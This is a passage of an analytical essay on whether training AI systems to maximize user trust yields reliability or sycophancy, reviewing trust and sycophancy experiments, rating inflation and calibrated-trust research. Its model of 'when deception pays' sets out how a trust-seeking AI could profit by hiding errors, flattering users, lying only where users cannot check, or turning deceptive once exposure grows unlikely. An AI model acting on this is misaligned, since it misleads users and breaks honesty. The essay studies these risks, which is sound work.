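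Commercial pressure to please users has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. The message linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also began letting customers choose a friendlier personality. The company says it wants "healthy engagement" and that people return because ChatGPT is useful. That is probably true of most of them, but a count of daily users doesn't distinguish them from people who return for validation.

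Companion apps may face a stronger version of this pressure. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback or engagement. One was the app from Chai Research, which has published work on training chatbots to keep users engaged. This training may not be the cause, because such apps also attract lonely people and encourage intimate conversations.

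Users of Cursor, which also trains its models on live feedback, are better placed to correct a model than most ChatGPT users are, because they can run the code and see whether it works. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job or confront a relative may never find out whether the advice was good, so their thumbs-up mostly reflects how the answer made them feel.

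## Does users' trust follow how reliable a system is?

The first reply to the Goodhart argument is that critics underestimate how well most users can judge whether an AI system deserves their trust. Programmers soon find out by running the code it writes. Other users notice when an assistant gets a train time wrong or invents a court case, and a friendlier tone does little to win back their trust.

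The reply requires only that an extra unit of effort raises measured trust more when it goes into reliability (*a* in premise 3) than into anything else (*b*). It doesn't require users to be good judges.

Some evidence suggests that errors sharply reduce people's trust in a system. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) describes earlier experiments in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it predicted better than humans did. In a simulated factory, people's trust in a system that spotted faulty items settled at a level that correlated with its accuracy, though its failures affected their trust more than its successes did. Errors may have a similar effect on trust in language models. *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) cites research in which wrong answers with misleading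 confidence estimates severely damaged trust, which then recovered very slowly.

But a heavy penalty for errors also makes it more valuable to hide them, because users can't penalize errors they don't see. The penalty favors reliability only if making fewer errors is easier than hiding them.

### What predicts trust?

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) combined earlier studies to find out what makes people trust robots. It compared a robot's performance, such as how often it failed or gave false alarms, with its other attributes, such as its personality, how human it seemed and how close it was to the person.

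| | Correlation with trust | Effect on trust in experiments (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.34 (5 studies) | 0.71 (2 studies) |
| Other attributes | 0.03 (5 studies) | 0.47 (8 studies) |

Here *d* is the difference between two groups' average trust, divided by the standard deviation. If trust follows a normal distribution, a *d* of 0.71 means that the average person with the better robot trusts it more than 76% of people with the worse robot trust theirs.

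The correlations fit the reply very well, since performance predicted trust and other attributes hardly did. The experiments fit it less well, because changing a robot's other attributes moved trust about two-thirds as much as changing its performance did. Experiments are the better guide to what a developer could achieve, because developers, like experimenters, change the system deliberately. The experimental figure for performance comes from only two studies, though their results were very similar.

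Even the correlation of 0.34 explains only about 12% of the variation in trust (0.34 squared), and the correlation differed between studies by far more than chance would predict. Nearly all the studies asked about trust once, after a single interaction, so they are weak evidence on whether people correct their trust over time.

Reliability can determine whether people use a machine at all. Hancock and colleagues describe a combat robot that went to Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly.

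A later meta-analysis, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2021), covered AI more broadly, using data from 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and other algorithms. Reliability predicted trust, but so did anthropomorphism (how human a system seems) and other factors that have no bearing on performance. Kaplan and colleagues say designers can use these findings to raise or lower trust as they require. In a 2021 talk, *Trust in AI*, Hancock, a coauthor of both meta-analyses, calls reliability critical but warns that their model could increase trust "even in Malevolent Systems!"

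### Experiments that change a system's accuracy

Yin and colleagues asked people to predict whether a speed dater would want to see their date again. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. After 20 rounds, they saw how accurate they and the model had been, then did 20 more.

In one experiment with 1,042 people, the model was right 55%, 80% or 100% of the time in the first half. In the second half, everyone saw the same predictions, 80% of which were correct. A better record in the first half made people more likely to switch to the model's prediction when they disagreed with it, and raised the trust they reported. Since the later predictions were identical, the difference must have come from what people had learned about the model.

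This is good evidence that accuracy can cause trust. But people read the model's accuracy on the screen and received no feedback on individual predictions. Few products regularly tell users how many of the last 20 answers were wrong. When Holland and colleagues gradually changed the accuracy of a system's recommendations without such a summary, reported trust stayed flat.

Yin and colleagues also found that a developer's claims about accuracy can affect trust, but less once people have seen how the model performs. They told 1,994 people that a model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate, or gave them no figure, and then showed everyone the same predictions. The claim explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before they saw a screen showing that the model had been right 80% of the time, and about 1% afterwards.

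A model's claimed accuracy influenced people less after they learned it had performed poorly than after they learned it had performed well. In another experiment, with 757 people, claimed accuracies of 60% and 90% made no detectable difference to how often people followed the model once they learned it had been right only 55% of the time. When it had been right every time, people still followed it more often if the claimed accuracy was higher. The wider gap between claims of 50% and 90% still made a difference even after a poor record.

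A developer may gain users' trust by stating a model's accuracy, even if the figure is unimpressive. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to detect deception with a model's help. They trusted its predictions more when they were told its accuracy, even when the stated figure was 50%. Lowering the stated figure from 87% to 50% reduced their trust only slightly.

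Other experiments support the reply more strongly. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers with accuracies of 3%, 76% and 97%, some of which explained their decisions more faithfully than others. More accurate classifiers always earned more trust, regardless of their explanations. McGrath and colleagues found very large effects, with *d* between 1.6 and 1.9, when they described imaginary self-driving cars, virtual assistants and medical apps as performing well or badly. But the differences in quality were enormous in both experiments, and McGrath and colleagues told participants about them explicitly. Users choosing between two good chatbots face a much harder comparison.

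The effect is smaller when people have to judge performance from noisy results. In *The Relationship Between Performance and Trust in AI in E-Finance*, people repeatedly decided how much of their money an AI should invest. The gap between the AI's returns and the returns people earned themselves explained less than 4% of the changes in this amount between turns. Some of this caution was sensible, since one good investment is weak evidence of skill.

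People may also notice an improvement without trusting the system more. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), participants used an image-detection system whose accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. The change in accuracy had no significant effect on their trust. Among participants who corrected the system's mistakes, those whose system improved were more likely to agree that it was updating correctly than those whose system stayed the same. But participants who made corrections trusted the system less than those who didn't, regardless of how its accuracy changed.

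In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt and Nourani (2026) also found that, on tasks with an objectively correct answer, giving feedback lowered people's trust in the system and their estimate of its accuracy, even when the system improved in response. Feedback had no such effect when it was a matter of opinion. Correcting mistakes probably makes people pay more attention to them. A developer who wanted higher trust scores could therefore stop asking users to report errors, but would then know less about which errors to fix.

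### Three studies of sycophancy

These experiments mostly varied accuracy without giving people anything to make up for its loss. Sycophancy is a harder test of the claim that trust follows reliability, because a sycophantic model gives users agreement or praise that they may enjoy more than a correct answer. Three studies of how sycophancy affects trust had different results.

Carro asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half of them used ordinary ChatGPT, and half used a version instructed to agree with them. Participants gave a first answer, consulted the model and then gave a final answer. They had to use the model for the first question but not for the other two. They could not look anything up, but after each question Carro showed half of each group the correct answer.

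Of the 50 participants given ordinary ChatGPT, 47 (94%) used the model and followed its answer on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 (58%) given the sycophantic version. Reported trust rose during the task among those using ordinary ChatGPT and fell among those given the sycophantic version, though by less than one point on a five-point scale.

These results support the reply, because people turned away from a model that told them what they wanted to hear. The 58% may overstate how many trusted it, since following a model that always agrees means keeping one's first answer. Sixteen people did this on all three questions without seeing a correct answer. Fifteen of them said afterwards that the model was neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 said this was because it tended to agree with them.

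The study has a weakness in how Carro selected participants. Carro excluded 70 of the original 170, either because they had not followed instructions or because the sycophantic model had malfunctioned and prioritized accuracy. Only people in the sycophantic group could be excluded for this malfunction, so the two groups may have differed in ways other than the model they used.

Experiments on personal advice found the opposite. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict that Reddit users had judged to be their fault, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized what they had done.

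Participants then rated the system on Ullman and Malle's questionnaire, which separates trust in performance from moral trust. The table shows how many points higher the ratings were for the sycophantic version, on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Performance trust | Moral trust | Willingness to use it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +0.47 | +0.61 | +0.83 |
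| Imagined conflict, with a reply labeled as human or AI (801 people) | +0.68 | +0.68 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict (800 people) | +0.43 | +0.45 | +0.61 |

The gains in trust in the first and third experiments were modest, at 6% to 9%. But in the experiment on real conflicts, those who used the sycophantic chatbot were also 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. Participants often described sycophantic models as objective, fair or honest. They also reported higher moral trust in these models, even though the questions about integrity were the ones that should have revealed flattery. A broader questionnaire may therefore not reveal it either.

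People trusted a reply less when Cheng and colleagues told them it came from an AI, but the reply influenced their view of the conflict just as much.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, so it is unclear whether approval raised trust or criticism lowered it. When they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. This uncertainty hardly matters to a company choosing between the two versions, because the sycophantic one would score higher on trust either way. The advice is also harder to assess in the real conflicts than in the imagined ones, because no outsiders had judged who was at fault, and some participants may have deserved the chatbot's support.

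Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, studied agreement and praise separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot. The chatbot either adopted the person's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and either complimented them or kept a neutral tone. The table shows how authentic people found each version, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Presents both sides | Adopts the user's opinion |
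|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Complimentary tone | 4.03 | 3.55 |

Agreement made the chatbot seem more authentic when its tone was neutral and less authentic when it also paid compliments. People trusted a chatbot more if they found it authentic, so Sun and Wang conclude that agreement affected trust in the same way. They calculated this effect indirectly and don't report a corresponding interaction in the trust scores themselves. Agreement also made people less annoyed and less inclined to look for flaws, which could raise trust too.

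The participants' comments help explain the pattern. One person who got both agreement and compliments compared the chatbot to a "yes man". Another, who got agreement in a neutral tone, thought the chatbot had agreed because the arguments were good. Cheng and colleagues found weak evidence of a similar effect. Sycophancy raised moral trust less when the reply was warm and human-like, but the confidence interval for this difference nearly included zero.

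### Does ease of checking explain the difference?

One explanation for these results is that users punish sycophancy when they can find out that it has misled them. They can look up the month in which Napoleon died, but not who was to blame for an argument between friends. Cheng and colleagues point out that the kind of sycophancy they studied is hard to verify.

Carro's experiment comes closest to a direct test, because only half the participants saw the correct answers. Among people who used the sycophantic model, reported trust fell significantly in the half that saw the answers (*p* = 0.0016) but not in the other half (*p* = 0.26). But Carro did not test whether the two declines differed, and with about 25 people in each half, they might not.

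People's behavior depended much less on seeing the correct answers. If the group was split evenly, 13 of the 25 people who saw them (52%) followed the sycophantic model throughout, compared with 16 of the 25 who didn't (64%). Both rates are far below the 94% for ordinary ChatGPT. Many people evidently didn't need to know the right answer to recognize that the model was just agreeing with them.

Perhaps users' trust depends on how obvious the sycophancy is. Carro describes the model's agreement as highly exaggerated, whereas the chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiment on real conflicts endorsed users' behavior about as often as leading commercial models do. Sun and Wang's results also favor this explanation. Their participants were giving opinions about self-driving cars, so the chatbot's agreement was equally hard to check whatever its tone. Ease of checking therefore can't explain why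 the agreement's effect on authenticity changed direction when compliments made it conspicuous.

The studies also compared sycophantic responses with different alternatives. Carro's was an ordinary chatbot that usually knew the answer, while Cheng and colleagues' told people they had behaved badly. People may distrust a critic even if the criticism is fair. The participants' aims probably differed too, since someone answering a quiz question wants the right answer, but someone describing a quarrel may want support.

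Familiarity with language models may also have affected trust. Most of Carro's participants already had considerable experience with them, and many thought this one was behaving abnormally. When asked whether they would keep using language models, 38% said they would under different conditions, such as with the standard version of ChatGPT. They may have distrusted an odd custom model more than sycophancy in general.

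Researchers could distinguish between the two main explanations by giving everyone the same questions while varying both how obvious the flattery is and whether people learn the correct answers. If checking the system's answers matters most, people should lose trust in even a subtly flattering system once they see the correct answers. If obviousness matters most, people should lose trust in a crudely flattering system whether or not they see the correct answers.

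Under either result, optimizing a model for trust could still make it sycophantic. If users punish only sycophancy they can check, a model can get dates right and still flatter users about their quarrels. If they punish only obvious sycophancy, training on trust could teach a model to stop complimenting users but keep agreeing with them. That would be worse than crude flattery in one respect, because users would have less reason to suspect it.

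But some of Sun and Wang's figures support the reply. The friendly chatbot that presented both sides scored 4.03 for authenticity, almost the same as the 4.09 for the neutral one that adopted the user's opinion. A developer who optimized only this score would have little reason to make a chatbot agree with users rather than present both sides.

### Why a correlation today doesn't settle the question

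Even if the AI systems people trust most today are also the most reliable, that may stop being true once developers train systems to be trusted.

Imagine that trust is simply the sum of reliability and charm. Across existing systems, the two vary independently, with a variance of 4 for reliability and 1 for charm. The correlation between trust and reliability is then

4 / (√4 × √5) ≈ 0.89,

which is very high. Now a developer retrains one system so that its reliability falls by 1 point and its charm rises by 3. Users trust it 2 points more, although it has become less reliable. The high correlation was no protection, because it came from systems whose makers had not made this trade.

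Yin and colleagues' experiments avoid part of this problem because they varied the accuracy people saw and measured how trust changed. Their results imply that *a* is greater than zero, at least when people learn how accurate a system is. But the reply holds only if *a* is greater than *b*, which also depends on how much effort each improvement takes.

Hancock and colleagues found that changes to a robot's performance had an average effect of 0.71 on trust, compared with 0.47 for changes to its other attributes. If these effects grow in proportion to effort, changing the other attributes gains more trust for the same effort whenever it takes less than 66% as much work as changing performance (0.47/0.71). Giving a robot a friendlier voice may well take less than 66% of the work of halving its failure rate. But if a robot crashes every morning because of one simple bug, an afternoon's work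 on reliability could gain a lot of trust.

Wen and colleagues came closer to testing this. Their training on human judgments raised approval but hardly changed accuracy. Defenders of the reply could say that the study's evaluators never faced the consequences of a mistake, so they lacked the experience that normally teaches people whom to trust.

A better experiment would train a model on trust and then measure its reliability. Researchers could take three copies of a model, train one on users' trust ratings and another on whether its answers were correct, and leave the third unchanged. People would use the models for tasks with known answers, such as small programming jobs or questions about tax rules. Some users would learn right away whether an answer was correct, others a week later, and the rest only after the experiment. The researchers would test each model on a separate set of tasks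 at several points during training, since reliability might rise at first and fall later.

If trust follows reliability well enough, the model trained on trust should become almost as accurate as the one trained on correct answers. If the Goodhart argument is right, the trust-trained model's trust ratings should keep rising after its accuracy stops improving, especially among users who don't learn the results. The experiment would need a model that is good enough at conversation to charm people, and it would have to last long enough for users to discover mistakes and change their minds.

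## Would an AI that valued long-term trust stay honest?

An AI that gained from keeping people's trust for years might do best by telling them the truth, because even people who are easy to fool in one conversation may be hard to fool for that long. Jan Kirchner, then a doctoral student in neuroscience, and the German science fiction writer Karl von Wendt made this argument in *Trust-maximizing AGI*, posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2022. The idea came out of AI Safety Camp, a nonprofit program where people work together on risks from advanced AI.

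They imagine an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people at most tasks, whose goal is to maximize the total trust that adults have in it over time. They compare trust to a tree, which takes years to grow and minutes to cut down. One exposed lie can destroy trust, and a lie becomes harder to maintain as time passes, while honesty can continue indefinitely. People still deceive each other because they usually need trust only for a while, as a politician may until the election or a scammer until the money arrives. A system that wanted trust for its own sake would be set back by exposure at any time.

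Kirchner and von Wendt concede that a system has more reason to deceive if it cares too little about the future, but might treat people alive today terribly if it cares too much. In their example, the system imprisons everyone to prevent wars until it has colonized other planets, because later generations might be grateful. They suggest giving future trust less weight than present trust, but don't say how much less.

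They also leave open how to measure trust. A system that maximized survey answers could bribe or threaten people into giving favorable ones. They propose combining several indicators, including how often people use the system and whether they follow its recommendations. This helps only if no single tactic raises all the indicators, and making errors harder to notice might well raise them all.

Their most serious concession is that deception becomes easier as a system learns more about people, while honesty takes no special ability. A powerful enough system might fool humans as easily as an owner fools a dog. They mention that a designer could require the system always to be honest, but then its honesty would come from that rule and not from the pursuit of trust.

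### When deception pays

A simple model makes the argument precise. Suppose an honest system earns trust h in every period, say a week. A deceptive one earns d until users expose it, which happens with probability q after each period, and nothing from then on. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the system gives to the next period compared with this one. Honesty is worth

h + δh + δ²h + … = h/(1 − δ).

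The deceptive system reaches each further period only if it has escaped exposure, so deception is worth d/(1 − δ(1 − q)). Deception pays when

d/h > (1 − δ(1 − q))/(1 − δ) = 1 + qδ/(1 − δ).

The table shows how much more trust per period deception must earn to be the better policy.

| Discount factor | q = 0.05 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| δ = 0.95 | 1.95 | 1.19 | 1.02 |
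| δ = 0.99 | 5.95 | 1.99 | 1.10 |

With a discount factor of 0.95 and a 5% chance of exposure each week, deception has to produce almost twice as much trust as honesty to be worthwhile. With a 1% chance, it has to produce only 19% more. The formula multiplies the chance of exposure, q, by a term that depends only on the system's patience, so a patient system will avoid even lies that are unlikely to be discovered. If q is zero, patience makes no difference.

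The top row describes training on ratings that users give at the end of a single conversation. Nothing that happens later affects the score, so δ is zero, and training rewards any lie that raises the rating, even one the user is certain to discover the next morning.

Developers could measure trust over a longer window. Suppose a developer adds up each user's trust over four weeks, counting every week equally, and users have a 5% chance of exposing a deceptive system each week. To match an honest system's score, the deceptive one has to gain 8% more trust each week until it is exposed. Over 52 weeks, it would need 179% more. But waiting a year for each score would make training very slow, and a user who leaves after a year may have had hundreds of conversations with the system. The developer would struggle to work out which of them made the user lose trust.

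The model also suggests that unreliable systems have the most to gain from deception. Suppose measured trust runs from 0 to 100. If users give an honest system 80, deception can raise its score by at most 25%. If they give it 40 because it is often wrong, deception can raise its score by up to 150%. A long horizon is therefore least effective at keeping unreliable systems honest, unless users detect their deception sooner.

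The tree comparison partly favors deception, because a liar gains sooner if honest trust takes years to grow and a lie can win trust at once. If honesty earns nothing for the first ten periods, the threshold falls from 1.95 to 1.17 at a discount factor of 0.95 and a 5% chance of exposure.

The system also repeats this calculation every week, so past honesty doesn't commit it to staying honest. If deception earns one and a half times as much trust as honesty and δ is 0.95, honesty is the better policy as long as the weekly chance of exposure is above about 2.6%. If the system then becomes skilled enough to lower that chance permanently to 1%, deception becomes the better policy. After years of real honesty, users would have no warning of the change.

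A system also doesn't have to follow one policy everywhere. If it lied only where users couldn't check, each lie would have almost no chance of being exposed, even if users would catch most lies told elsewhere.

### What readers of the proposal objected to

One reader of the post pointed out that the system could switch to gaming the measure as soon as it was able to. The authors agreed that any reward can be gamed in principle, but answered that gaming would undermine "justified" long-term trust. This answer replaces measured trust with something close to warranted trust, which developers can't measure directly. The authors admitted that they had left out the hard part, defining trust in a way a system can't exploit.

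Another reader imagined a system that gained trust quickly by deception and then killed everyone before they found out, leaving its last ratings permanently high. The authors replied that trust summed over time stops growing when nobody is left to trust the system, so the system would have a reason to keep people alive. The reader accepted this for an ideal planner but thought a system learning by trial and error might still get stuck with a deceptive strategy, and the authors agreed that this could happen.

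This matters beyond the extreme example because today's training methods also work by trial and error. A system that has been deceiving its users may have to reveal the deception to become honest, and lose their trust immediately. Small steps toward honesty would then lower its score, even if honesty from the start would have led to a higher score.

A third objection was that people often forgive known lies. Followers who believe a political leader is on their side tend to keep supporting the leader after learning that the leader has lied. The paper distinguished between believing what leaders say and believing that they serve one's interests. Supporters may lose the first kind of trust but keep the second.

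That is a plausible account of political loyalty, but it weakens the case for honesty. Suppose that after exposure, users' trust returns at once to a fraction r of what an honest system would have. The threshold becomes

1 + (1 − r)qδ/(1 − δ).

If r is 0.8, δ is 0.95 and q is 0.05, the threshold is 1.19 instead of 1.95. Users who forgive and return to 80% of their former trust therefore lower the threshold as much as making exposure five times less likely would.

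### What happens to reputations in markets

Economists use similar reasoning to explain why sellers deliver good products even when buyers cannot inspect them in advance. A seller with a good reputation can charge more, and cheating one customer puts later sales at risk. This incentive works only if customers later learn whether the product was good and others hear about it.

On eBay, ratings seem to reveal a seller's quality quickly. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, used the site's data to fit a model of how buyers rate sellers. In the model, 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type, roughly whether the seller is good or bad, more than 95% of the time. This supports the argument that an AI that valued long-term trust would stay honest, since a large AI company has 25 conversations in a fraction of a second. But an eBay buyer knows whether the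 parcel arrived and what was in it. Chatbot users often don't know whether an answer was right, and more conversations don't help if none of them reveals the error.

Sellers can also earn good ratings without good products. *Harvesting Ratings* models competition between an established firm and a newcomer whose quality buyers don't know. Buyers rate value for money, and later buyers can't tell whether a good rating reflects quality or a discount. A low-quality newcomer may therefore cut its price at first to collect good ratings that help it later. An AI company that offers a mediocre assistant for free could benefit in the same way.

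Ratings can also become less informative over time, even if nobody games them. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online marketplace for freelancers. The share of workers who received a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Average ratings also rose in the four other online marketplaces for which they had data.

Better work could have caused the rise in public ratings, so Filippas and colleagues looked for other signs of how satisfied employers were. For a time, the website also asked employers for a private rating that neither the worker nor future employers could see. Average private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave the worker four or five stars in public.

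Employers' written comments also suggest that ratings were inflated. Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early reviews to predict star ratings from the text, then applied it to later reviews. The comments had become more positive, but the ratings had risen much faster, and the researchers estimate that inflation caused more than half of the increase. Employers who called a job "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

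Filippas and colleagues propose that ratings rise because employers don't like to harm workers. As bad ratings become rarer, each one does more damage, which makes employers even more reluctant to give them. A change to the website supports this explanation. After collecting private ratings for ten months, the website began to publish workers' average private scores, in batches that usually hid who had given which rating. Workers were no more able to retaliate than before, but a low score could now make it harder for them to get jobs. Private ratings started rising immediately, while the tone of the written comments changed little.

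In the exposure model, trust therefore falls in the data only if users discover a problem and also report it. If users have a 5% chance of discovering a deception each week, but only one in five of those who do lets it affect their rating, the effective q is 1%, and the threshold drops from 1.95 to 1.19. A developer who tracked ratings for years could also mistake rating inflation for growing trust.

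The effect is probably weaker for most AI systems. Users don't need to worry that a low rating will keep a chatbot from finding work, and Filippas and colleagues expect less rating inflation where the relationship is less personal, as when shoppers rate products on Amazon. Companion apps may be an exception, because some users feel attached to a chatbot and may not want to give it a low rating.

### Do people forgive lies more easily than mistakes?

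The argument that an AI valuing long-term trust would stay honest assumes that getting caught in a deception badly damages trust. *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) tested part of this in the laboratory. Participants' trust in someone who had behaved in an untrustworthy way could recover after a consistent series of trustworthy actions. When the same behavior came with deception, trust never fully recovered. A promise to change sped up the recovery, but it worked less well after a lie.

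This supports the claim that lies damage trust more than failures do. A system that expects users to discover an error should admit it, since users can forgive an error more fully than a cover-up. The participants were judging other people, though, and users may not see a chatbot's false statement as a lie. They know that language models make things up by accident, and they usually can't tell an invented answer that raised the model's score from an ordinary mistake. If they treat both as mistakes, deception reduces their trust only as much as a mistake would.

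Some lies may even increase trust after people discover them. *Prosocial Lies* (2014) cites a large body of research that finds deception especially harmful to trust, but its own experiments found the opposite for lies that help the person who hears them. Participants played the trust game, in which one player decides how much money to pass to another, who can keep it or return some. They passed more money to someone who had told an altruistic lie, whether they had heard the lie themselves or only watched.

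The game measures whether people expect kindness from someone, not whether they believe what that person says next. Someone might lend money to a friend who praises every meal but not rely on that friend's opinion of a restaurant. Even so, a trust measure that rewards apparent kindness could rise after users realized they were being flattered. In the model, r would then be greater than 1, and a higher chance of exposure would make deception more attractive.

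### Can being trusted make a system trustworthy?

So far the argument has treated trust as a reward for the system, but among people trust can also change how the trusted person behaves. In *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2004) describes trust in a full sense as openly relying on someone and expecting this to give them more reason to prove reliable. A manager may leave a new employee in charge of the shop partly because the employee will want to live up to that trust.

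Pettit gives two grounds for this expectation. The other person may already be trustworthy, and so respond when someone counts on them. Or they may want others to think well of them, and so try to keep the good opinion that trust expresses. Pettit doubts that either ground is secure between people who know each other only through the internet.

A trust-maximizing AI would resemble the person who wants others' good opinion. That motive favors reliability only when letting someone down would damage the opinion, so it depends on exposure, as in the model. An employee who cares only about the manager's opinion has no reason not to steal from a till that nobody counts. One who cares that the manager is relying on them would leave the money alone, and this second motive could keep a system honest when q is zero. Rewarding a system for its trust score doesn't select for the second motive, because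 systems with either motive earn the same score whenever they behave the same way, and a system with the first can earn more when nobody will find out.

Trust can even have the opposite effect to the one Pettit describes. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a simulated user's belief that the chatbot was infallible only signaled that he would reward bad advice. A developer could penalize a model for misleading people when the developer knows the truth and the user doesn't, but the developer would then be rewarding honesty rather than trust.

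## Is calibrated trust a safer target?

Both replies assume that more trust is good as long as it comes from being reliable or honest. Following Lee and See, most researchers who try to calibrate trust in automation reject the level of trust as a target and hold that a system should help people trust it as much as it deserves. Under this target, charming someone who already trusts the system too much would lower its score, which seems to remove the incentive behind the Goodhart argument.

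### What calibrated trust means

Trust is calibrated when its level matches the system's reliability. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. They also want trust to have good resolution, meaning that it changes noticeably when capability does. If someone rates their trust in every program at 6 or 7 out of 10, whether the program is right half the time or nearly always, their trust has poor resolution. Finally, they want trust to be specific, so that a driver might trust a car's lane-keeping on a clear motorway but not in snow.

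Without resolution and specificity, trust that matches accuracy on average can hide serious mistakes. Suppose a program answers 80 common legal questions with 95% accuracy and 20 rare ones with 20% accuracy. It gets 76 + 4 = 80 of the 100 right. A user who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated overall, but will probably accept all 16 wrong answers to the rare questions. A user who is calibrated case by case would look up the rare questions.

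*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, judges calibration by whether trust and reliance track what a system can do in the conditions users encounter. It criticizes much research for still asking people for a single overall rating.

### Measuring reliance case by case

Researchers usually measure case-by-case calibration through behavior. Overreliance is following a system when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting its advice when it is right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer before they see the advice, and count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree. They then calculate two shares:

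- *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

Imagine a doctor and a program that disagree about 20 scans, each of which either shows a tumor or doesn't.

| | Program right, doctor switches | Program right, doctor doesn't switch | Program wrong, doctor switches | Program wrong, doctor doesn't switch |
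|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine scans | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Unusual scans | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The doctor's relative AI reliance is 9/12 = 75%, and their relative self-reliance is 3/8 = 37.5%. The doctor gets 9 + 3 = 12 answers right, the same number as if they had always followed the program.

These shares depend on how each case turned out, which the doctor could not know in advance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each side is to be right, given the available information. (This is a different Guo from the one who simulated robots.) Suppose the doctor can tell routine scans from unusual ones. The program is right in nine of the ten disagreements about routine scans and three of the ten about unusual ones. The best policy is to follow it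 on every routine scan and no unusual one, which gives 9 + 7 = 16 correct answers. Even this policy involves one case of overreliance and three of underreliance.

The ideal decision-maker switches 10 times and the doctor switched 14 times, so the doctor relied on the program too often. To see how much this cost, imagine an ideal decision-maker who has to switch 14 times. They would choose all ten routine scans and four unusual ones, and on average would get

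9 + (4 × 0.3) + (6 × 0.7) = 14.4

answers right. Switching too often therefore cost 16 − 14.4 = 1.6 correct answers, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The doctor lost another 14.4 − 12 = 2.4 by switching in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. (They express both as a share of what the ideal policy gains over always following or always ignoring the AI, whichever is better. Here that gain is 4, so the losses are 40% and 60%.)

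Correcting only the overall level of reliance can lead to fewer correct answers. If the doctor stopped switching in four of the 14 cases, chosen at random, their level of reliance would be ideal. But the program was right in nine of those 14 cases, so the expected number of correct answers would fall from 12 to about 10.9.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from an experiment using questions from the American law school admission test, in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. People followed the AI more often than was ideal but lost very little by doing so. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, people who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's relied on it closer to the ideal amount but were slightly worse at choosing when to do so. The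 ideal in these calculations is generous because it in effect uses the outcome of each case in the data, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

### Systems that respond to their users' trust

A system could pursue calibrated trust by changing its behavior when a user's trust is very high or very low. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason tested this with a simulated AI. Members of the public answered 30 science questions, and doctors diagnosed 30 fictional patients. For each one, participants gave an initial answer, saw the AI's prediction and stated confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust from 0 to 10. The AI was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence. Each version of the experiment had 30 people for the science questions or 20 doctors for the diagnoses.

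When the AI did not adapt, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The adaptive AI gave a short argument for its answer when trust was below 5. This reduced underreliance at those moments by 13% to 31% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10% to 19%, depending on the task. In a second experiment, the AI gave reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8. This reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Giving supporting arguments every time worked less well and made doctors' decisions worse. With a real language model, the small Llama-3.1-8B, using both methods raised accuracy at moments of high or low trust from 58.4% to 67.8%.

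Srinivasan and Thomason also tried delays. Making people wait ten seconds before deciding reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, the system displayed a message that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning, and this did not improve decisions. A developer who wanted to increase trust might still keep the message if users found it reassuring.

These results are promising but come from fairly small groups, and the method needs information that most products don't have. Participants reported their trust after every question and always learned the correct answer. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from recent interactions, their best estimate correlated with reported trust at only 0.51, and none of their methods was good at spotting moments of high or low trust.

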